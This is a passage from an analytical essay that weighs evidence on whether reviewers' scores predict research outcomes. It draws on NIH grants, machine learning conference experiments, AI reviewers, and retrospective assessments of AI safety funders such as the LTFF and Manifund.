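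### Two readings of the same NIH grants

The NIH has far more data than Novo Nordisk, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied 137,215 R01 grants that began between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, which is the share of applications that the same committee rated at least as highly, so a lower score is better. The funded grants' scores averaged 14, with a standard deviation of 10.

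Li and Agha compared grants from the same year and the same committee, controlling for the applicant's publications, past grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. It was also associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so reviewers were better at predicting big successes than ordinary output, which is encouraging for hits-based funders. Since the comparison controls for what a reviewer could learn from a CV, the committees seem to have learned something more from the proposals.

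Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores of 20 or better, arguing that worse scores no longer matter because the NIH seldom funds proposals that receive them. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

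These findings are compatible because Li and Agha describe averages and Fang and colleagues describe how far individual grants fall from them. In the reanalysis, a difference of one percentile point went with a difference of about 10 citations, so ten points went with almost 100. The average grant in the full dataset received 291 citations. But individual grants' citation counts typically differed from what their scores predicted by about 600. Such scores are therefore very little help in comparing two proposals, but an agency that makes thousands of grants can get noticeably more citations by following them.

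Part of that slope may have nothing to do with reviewers. Fang and colleagues point out that papers now cite more work than they used to and that the NIH has become stricter about which proposals it funds, so recent grants have both better scores and more citations. They couldn't adjust for this, but Li and Agha did by comparing grants within the same year.

The two teams also agree that the scores predict results best among the top-rated grants. Li and Agha estimate that a grant with a score near 0 produces 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one with a score of 10, which is about as many such papers as the average grant produces. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference is 0.0004. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but among the rest, grants with neighbouring scores didn't differ significantly.

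The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can identify the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones but can't rank those between 2% and 20%, where the NIH's funding cutoff usually falls. This may go too far, because scores can be weakly related to results across a range even if the differences between neighboring scores are too small to detect. The review also notes that panels' apparent success in identifying the top proposals could reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments for the applicant's record answer some of that objection, though probably not all of it.

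Two NIH staff members, Lindner and Nakamura (2015), rejected both kinds of analysis in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. They argue that no study of funded grants alone can test the scores, mainly because those grants cover too narrow a range of scores, a problem called range restriction. In their example, the correlation between an air force screening test for trainee pilots and later success fell from 0.64 to 0.18 when only the top 13% were counted. They also found that the NIH made about 15% of its awards out of order, because staff chose some projects over others with better scores. They say a proper test would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores.

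The closest thing to that test happened by accident, when a US stimulus law briefly gave one NIH institute enough money to fund 165 projects that had missed its funding line. According to Wang, these earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects that had cleared it. The extra projects were shorter and cheaper, and staff had not chosen them at random, but the result fits the view that scores near the line predict little about a project's results.

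### How well reviewers agree

If reviewers disagree about which proposals are good, their individual scores can't all be accurate. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues measured agreement by recreating the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers of the same proposal. Their university, UW–Madison, said this meant that once a panel had removed the weaker proposals, its scores could not distinguish between the rest.

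Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still reached different views. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

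The main objection to the study is that all of these applications had eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used real scores from the NIH and another reviewing body to show that range restriction alone can produce such a result. The original study therefore doesn't show that peer review is random. But this objection is less reassuring for a funder that has already rejected the weak proposals and must choose among strong ones.

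Agreement is better across a full range of applicants, but still low. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer, and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score of the three to five reviewers each application typically had. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

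Reviewers the funders picked for their expertise disagreed with each other slightly more than ordinary panel members did. That doesn't necessarily make them worse judges. If the Novo Nordisk findings are right, specialists know things that others don't, and two specialists may disagree because they know different things. Generalists can agree because they all notice the same superficial strengths.

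Reviewers agree more often on which applications to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined whether pairs of reviewers placed applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and expertise made almost no difference. Some of the gap arises because fundable scores ran only from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers could differ more over a poor application and still both score it as unfundable.

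### Drawing lots near the bar

If scores can't separate good proposals from slightly better ones, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of proposals and choose among these at random. Two of the group argue for this at greater length in *Research Funding*. Heyard and colleagues' version for the Swiss funder is much narrower and draws lots only among proposals near the funding line whose rank is uncertain.

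The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also tried a lottery. Mesa reported in *Q&A* that the foundation planned to award some grants by a mix of committee selection and chance for three years, hoping to reduce bias and fund more innovative work. The trial covered its $500,000 project grants and $800,000 interdisciplinary grants, which together made up roughly a tenth of its spending on research projects. The article has no results because Mesa wrote it as the trial was starting.

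How much a lottery lowers the average value of funded projects depends on how many proposals enter it. Suppose the funder in the constructed round approves its 80 best-scoring proposals outright and draws lots among the next 40 for the last 20 grants. The average true value of its projects falls only from 1.24 to 1.23. If it instead chooses all 100 projects by lot from the top 200 proposals, as in the proposal for the NIH, the average falls to 0.99, and the funder loses a fifth of the gain from its reviewers' scores. If reviewers are best at recognising the top 2%, as the NIH data suggest, a wide lottery also makes less use of their most useful judgements.

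A wide lottery may still be worthwhile if it saves applicants enough time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models scientists who keep improving a proposal as long as the better chance of funding is worth the research they give up. In the model, scientists put less effort into proposals for a lottery because the standard for qualifying is lower and qualifying earns only a chance of a grant.

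The table applies the model's illustrative numbers to a funder that can afford 15% of applicants, assuming reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, and most are close to 0.25.

| Average per funded project | Fund the best 15% | Draw lots among the best 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.63 | 0.38 |
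| Net gain | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds worse projects but still does more good, because competing for grants uses up most of the value that the competition creates. But Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from data. A funder could also save applicants' time by asking for shorter proposals.

The main argument against lotteries is that weak information is better than none. Wang tested this on papers rejected by a machine learning conference and found that those with the best average scores got more citations than a random selection. A funder that thinks its reviewers are poor could also recruit more reviewers, or match them better to proposals, before giving up on their judgement. The case for a narrow lottery is stronger, since it has almost no downside and spares reviewers an argument they can't settle. It also gives the funder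 the random comparison it needs to measure the effect of its grants.

### What carries over to AI safety

The evidence on how much reviewers agree probably applies best to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on how anyone measures results. If AI safety reviewers agree about as well as the Norwegian ones, the average of the LTFF's usual two or three votes had a reliability of between 0.3 and 0.55. A difference of a few tenths of a point near its funding threshold would then have been very weak evidence that one proposal was better than another.

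An AI safety funder could also measure expertise the same way, by comparing each proposal with its reviewers' papers and blog posts. This would be especially useful at SFF, where one recommender's enthusiasm is enough to fund a project. If that recommender works on the subject, the Novo Nordisk results suggest trusting their ranking of projects but discounting how strongly they praise them. If not, their enthusiasm may be weak evidence. But AI safety is a small field, and the people who know a subject best have often worked with the applicant. Novo Nordisk excluded reviewers with a conflict of interest, which is easier in medicine because there are more specialists.

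The effect sizes don't carry over to the LTFF. The NIH mostly compares long, detailed proposals from established scientists, whereas many LTFF applicants were students or recent graduates who had little track record and submitted short applications. Their proposals may vary more in quality, which would make the weak ones easier to spot, but reviewers also have less information about each one.

Citations are also a worse guide in AI safety than in medicine. Lindner and Nakamura doubt them even in medicine, because scientists tend to cite papers that support their own case, and some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. In AI safety, a high count can be a sign of harm, because researchers also cite techniques that mostly make models more capable. A grant that produced such a technique would rank among the funder's best in a study that measures results by citations.

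## Do reviewers' scores predict results? Evidence from machine learning

Machine learning is the closest large field to technical AI safety, and a project like the $80,000 detector would probably lead to a paper for one of its conferences. Some of these conferences publish their reviewers' scores, and several have run experiments on their own reviewing. But nearly all of this evidence concerns research ideas or finished papers, not grants. A reviewer of a finished paper can see the results, which a funder has to guess.

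### Scoring ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, came closest to testing what a funder does. They took research ideas that experts had already scored, recruited other researchers to carry them out, and asked new reviewers to score the results. Human researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety.

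Each of the 43 researchers chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. They could change details such as the test data, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a four-page paper. Four or five experts then reviewed each project without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of the idea.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
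|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant if each project counts as one data point, so the AI ideas clearly lost their advantage but may not have been worse.

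Within each group, the ideas that scored better mostly didn't turn out better. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Pooling the two gives about 0.02, with a 95% range of roughly −0.3 to 0.3. In the constructed round, scores correlated with measured results at 0.50 among all applicants, so these reviewers were probably less accurate than the invented ones, though a weak relationship remains possible. Range restriction is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of choosing the ones with the best scores.

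One reason for the poor match is that reviewers of the plans often assumed the method would work. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict", then judged what the paper would be worth if the experiments succeeded. Suppose a project would deserve a 7 if its method works and a 3 if it doesn't, and the method has a 30% chance of working. The expected score is 4.2, but a reviewer who assumes success gives it a 7. The Federation of American Scientists asked for probability and value separately to prevent this kind of mistake.

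The finished work also exposed weaknesses that reviewers had missed, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with established methods. One AI-written plan called for a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included evaluations by human experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Reviewers had found at least one of these plans exciting largely because of the human evaluation. Leaving out all six doesn't change the main result.

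The study may understate how well a funder can choose. Its researchers had to stick to someone else's method, whereas a grantee can abandon a failing plan. A funder who backs a good researcher with a mediocre plan may therefore still get good work. The projects were also short and covered one narrow kind of research. The final scores are still opinions, from reviewers who spent an average of 52 minutes on each review.

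The result for AI ideas may already be out of date. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on ten ways models misbehave. For one of these, deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But that comparison came after testing, so it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the best method from a written plan.

### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The organisers described the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

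| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Each accepted only about a quarter, so a second committee would have replaced half of the accepted list.

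In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.58. By the same measure, the average scores of Norwegian grant panels had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Machine learning reviewers therefore seem to agree with each other about as much as grant reviewers do, even though they can see the results of the research they score.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for hits-based funders. NIH panels, by contrast, seemed to predict results best among their top-rated grants. The NeurIPS choices also depended on whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than its quality.

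Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers to explain the disagreements. They called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some authors had replied fully only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have exaggerated the disagreement.

Reviews at another large conference, ICLR, have since become less informative. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed first-round scores from the 2023 to 2027 conferences, a period in which the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. They estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% risk of rejection at the start of the period and 25%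 at the end. They define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, so a prejudice shared by all reviewers would count as quality.

Through 2025, the decline came from fewer papers getting clearly high scores and more bunching near the acceptance line, not from reviewers disagreeing more. In 2027 the conference also used a rating scale with four levels instead of six, and papers got about three reviews instead of four. In the simulations, these two changes account for most of that year's loss of accuracy, partly because 21% of papers tied at the acceptance line. A grant funder with few reviewers and a coarse scale would have the same problem.

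Discussion at ICLR roughly doubled the correlation between reviewers' scores, mainly because reviewers who had given low scores raised them. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding any information about the papers, and found that agreement rose but the accepted list got worse. Real discussions can add information, so they may lead to better decisions than the simulated ones.

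### Do scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for its 414 accepted papers and for 680 rejected ones they could find elsewhere. They took the logarithm of the counts so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation with reviewers' scores was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

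Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Some of this difference arises because accepted papers' scores span a narrower range, which weakens their correlation with citations. If scores predicted citations equally well across the whole range, and a quarter of papers were accepted, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation was 0.05, a shortfall that chance could just about explain.

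Later conferences show a similar pattern. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 among accepted ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, and about 0.1 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variation, about as much as NIH scores explained among funded grants.

Authors may be better judges of their own work than reviewers are. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 ICML conference to rank them, then counted citations over 16 months. The table compares each author's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked papers.

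| Average citations | Highest by author's ranking | Lowest by author's ranking | Highest by reviewers' final score | Lowest by reviewers' final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Rejected papers | 12 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The difference in citations between authors' highest- and lowest-ranked papers is statistically significant, but the difference between the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest is not. A funder could ask an applicant with several ideas to rank them before deciding which to fund. This wouldn't help it choose between applicants, and applicants might rank their ideas differently if money depended on it. Authors may also promote their favourite papers harder, which would earn those papers more citations whatever their quality. Authors' rankings are also fallible, since co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their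 joint submissions to NeurIPS in 2021.

All these comparisons measure results by citations. But Hoepner and colleagues point out that a field's popularity and an author's fame affect citations regardless of the quality of the work. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations don't measure adoption in industry or influence on public policy, and much AI safety research is supposed to help in those ways.

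Suppose a reviewer could predict perfectly which safety projects AI developers will adopt, and that adoption correlates with citations at only 0.2. The reviewer's scores would then correlate with citations at 0.2, about the same as real reviewers' scores. A reviewer who knew nothing about safety but favoured fashionable topics might predict citations better. So the correlation between scores and citations, whether weak or strong, doesn't establish how well reviewers judge impact.

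*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared reviewers' scores for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 with the papers' disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper redirects later research. The average score had almost no correlation with disruptiveness, and accepted papers were no more disruptive than rejected ones. This measure is also calculated from citations, so it misses the same effects on industry and policy.

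### AI systems as reviewers

AI models can score thousands of proposals cheaply, and in some tests they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 and with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, and the experts' average correlated with the scores of the three best AI judges at 0.51 to 0.59.

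In a much larger test, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas and found only weak agreement. The models rated almost everything as acceptable, including weak ideas that the experts marked harshly. This is a serious defect for a funder that rejects most applications, because it needs a reviewer who can tell mediocre proposals from good ones.

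AI judges may also favour AI-written work. In the same study, they rated AI-written hypotheses as clearly more novel than the scientists' own, but the expert ratings didn't support this. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human ones. Human judges then compared the 15 pairs where the AI-written paper had the largest lead, and preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) instead found that AI reviews were more generous to all papers, but no more so to those written with AI help. Si and colleagues' human reviewers had overrated AI ideas too, so a funder can't assume that adding people to the panel removes the problem.

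Agreement with experts is a poor test of AI reviewers if the experts are often wrong. A few studies compare AI reviewers' judgments with citation counts instead. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested how well human and AI reviewers identified the 13 most-cited papers among 126 from ICLR. The ten papers with the highest human scores included five of the 13, while the top tens from various AI methods included between one and four. Ten papers chosen at random would include about one on average.

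*ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI reviewer, trained on citations, whose ratings matched later citations better than human scores did. The comparison used papers that conferences had rejected and that were later published elsewhere. The AI's advantage remained after adjustments for field and year, so popular subjects don't fully explain it. But a funder that used it would be choosing projects for their predicted citations, with all the drawbacks of that measure.

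AI reviews seem more useful for checking details than for judging importance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a trial at the AAAI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but said the AI had trouble telling important problems from minor ones. A funder could use AI to find errors in a proposal and leave the scoring to people.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned part of ICML 2026 to one of two rules. One banned reviewers from using AI, and the other let them use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, and acceptance rates barely differed. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted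 using it in a forbidden way. The trial therefore tested the effect of the rules, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI chose the scores.

### Ratings of AI safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal. Pairs of reviewers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would mean a correlation of about 0.1 between reviewers.

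The task was in some ways harder than a normal funding round. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal and sometimes assessed work outside their area. The AI system had also filtered its proposals for quality several times, which would have removed many of the weak ones and left fewer proposals that reviewers could easily agree on.

Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They compared each researcher's revised scores with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that agreement wouldn't count if partners had just persuaded each other. Overall agreement was 49% after the discussions, so discussion alone didn't help. But agreement with the other pair was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and 83% when that researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart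 on the five-point scale. The 83% figure comes from only about 20 comparisons.

A funder could easily copy this by recording each reviewer's confidence and giving less weight to uncertain votes. It would still have to decide what to do with the many proposals that no reviewer is confident about.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. The most common reason, at 23%, was that they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More discussion may not settle these last two kinds of disagreement, but a small experiment could settle some of the factual ones.

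Baig and colleagues used 92 of the clearest comparisons to test AI models. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The rest were close to chance. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, which is closer to a funder's usual task, Fable 5 reached 69%.

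These figures measure agreement, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. Carrying them out would cost far more than the earlier study of prompting ideas, in which Si and colleagues paid their researchers about $2,700 per project. The human-written proposals that Baig and colleagues used as examples allowed up to $60,000 each for computing alone.

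## What became of funded AI safety projects

Nobody has carried out those 135 proposals, but funders have paid for hundreds of others, and many are old enough to judge. The LTFF alone made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. The most complete public review of what those grants achieved appears to cover 23 of them.

### The 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund

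In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, by which time the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, then judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose. He contacted few people, partly to save money and partly to find out how much he could learn from a cheap review.

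| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Below hopes | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six projects with unknown outcomes also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He describes the overall success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money (41%) than to their share of the number of grants.

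He found that rate disappointing, but added that it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. We can't tell from the table, because it doesn't show how much good each project did. One of the six best grants could have been worth more than the other 22 combined.

Even a clear success was hard to value. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 for his videos on AI safety, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving Miles's other sources of income part of the credit. He rated the grant better than expected, but couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He relied largely on the organiser's own account to evaluate a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow.

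Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. The fund may have given experience too little weight, or it may have deliberately backed beginners for a small chance of a larger success. People with a track record are also easier to find online, so a review based on web searches could exaggerate their advantage.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose these projects for its April 2019 grants by a mixture of independent voting and discussion. Sempere did not have their votes to compare with his ratings, so none of this tests the fund's scores. He also had no rejected applicants, and no second assessor to show whether someone else would have rated the projects the same way.

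The votes would not have helped much, because Sempere could judge the results of only 17 projects. Among the winners in the constructed round, the correlation between scores and measured results was 0.23. A study of 17 projects would detect a correlation that weak only about one time in seven.

### Later criticism and outside assessments

*Review of past grants* (2024) criticised the LTFF on the basis of one failure. In July 2022 the fund gave a small company $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game.

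The manager who had led the evaluation agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. The fund also had more money than good projects at the time. Another manager said grantees sent progress reports every six months. The manager added that the fund had commissioned some reviews of its past grants but was unhappy with the results. Paying in stages would have limited the loss, but agreeing on the criteria for each payment could easily have doubled the time it took to evaluate an application.

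In the discussion that followed, two participants disagreed widely about the impact of an earlier game, even though everyone could see how popular it had been. The game, about an AI that makes paperclips, had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it, and thought it had almost no traceable long-term impact. Another knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

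Outside assessors have mostly examined how the LTFF made decisions. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* concluded that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic selection process. It also found that the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and answered applicants too slowly, mainly because it had not kept up with the growth in applications. Giving What We Can spent about ten working days on each assessment, including planning and correspondence. It recommended the LTFF to donors, partly because it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks.

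It also recommended a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, thought Longview had the better process but could not tell which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. Longview's grantmakers did not have to forecast a grant's results, and Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Failed projects are less likely to be renewed, so this check would miss many failures.

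Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can hoped to assess several replacements in 2026, but only one of the eight funders it approached was ready, and that one works on nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can plans to assess the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. The new fund has promised regular public reports that assess impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

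### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund (2026) has tried to quantify one success. In August 2023, four of its individual grantmakers, called regrantors, gave $143,000 in initial funding to Timaeus, a new group studying how neural networks develop during training. Including a later grant from SFF, Timaeus raised $599,700 that year. In June 2026, it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million.

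Manifund treats these donations as if they were investments in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compares that with what Timaeus raised in 2023:

$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund's regrantors had given away $5.2 million in total, so by this measure one grant more than paid for the whole programme.

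The result depends heavily on the 20% share of credit given to Timaeus. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then lowers Timaeus's share because much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. This omission doesn't show that Timaeus contributed little, but 5% would be as easy to defend as 20%.

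The size of the grant is uncertain too. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The table shows what Manifund's $143,000 would be worth under different assumptions.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Counting all $160 million | Counting the $108 million base |
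|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |

Timaeus would have to deserve about 14% of the full grant, or just over 20% of the base, to cover the $5.2 million budget. Resolution also plans to pass some of the base on to other groups.

Manifund says it also assumes that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself in each round. Raising 53 times as much money would then imply that the organisation was worth 53 times as much. But new investors dilute the shares of earlier ones. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself every year, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have left its first backers with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share. Their $7.6 million would then be $3.9 million.

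The calculation also doesn't adjust for the growth in available funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If an equally good project can now raise six times as much, adjusting for that reduces the 53-fold return to about ninefold and the value of the stake to $1.3 million.

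Even with better inputs, the calculation would measure fundraising, not research impact. Investors in a company expect it to eventually make profits, which anyone can count. Resolution's $160 million is for research that the group has yet to do. If the research fails, Coefficient Giving will have lost $160 million, but the grant will still count as a return under Manifund's method.

The grant is evidence that an experienced funder thinks highly of the team. It isn't an independent check on Manifund's choice, though, because funders influence one another. Manifund believes that early public comments by two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. Coefficient Giving had already given Timaeus two grants in 2025, totalling $3.5 million. If each funder partly trusts the previous one's judgement, a project can keep raising money without anyone closely checking its results.

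It is unclear how much difference Manifund's $143,000 made to Timaeus. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 within a few months, and might have done so without Manifund's grant. Jesse Hoogland, the group's founder, says the early money let the team start months sooner. If comments from Manifund's regrantors persuaded SFF, Manifund deserves more credit, but SFF's grant is weaker evidence that the regrantors were right about Timaeus, because SFF didn't reach its view independently.

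A better test would be whether other researchers use what Timaeus discovers. FutureSearch has made a forecast on roughly this question, which should resolve at the end of 2028.

### Choosing the successes afterwards

Timaeus comes first in a list of top grants that Manifund published while raising money for its 2026 programme.

| Project | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution |
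| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Produced widely used interpretability tools |
| WMDP, a test of models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | Became a standard test for methods that remove such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, which reports on China and AI | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
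| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |

These grants went to seven of the 201 projects that Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts. They total about $741,000, or a seventh of the money the programme has given away. Manifund asked an AI agent to rank its grants in retrospect and chose six of the agent's top eight.

Manifund argues that a few very successful grants are enough to justify the whole programme. This is correct if one grant did more good than the whole programme cost and none of the others did serious harm, no matter how many achieved nothing.

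But Manifund's list of successes doesn't show that its regrantors are good at choosing. Suppose that 3% of applicants' projects will do very well, and that a funder picks 200 applicants at random. It can expect six successes, with only a 0.2% chance of finding none, so it could publish a similar list. A donor deciding whom to trust with the next $5 million needs to know whether the regrantors found more successes than another funder would have with the same money and applicants.

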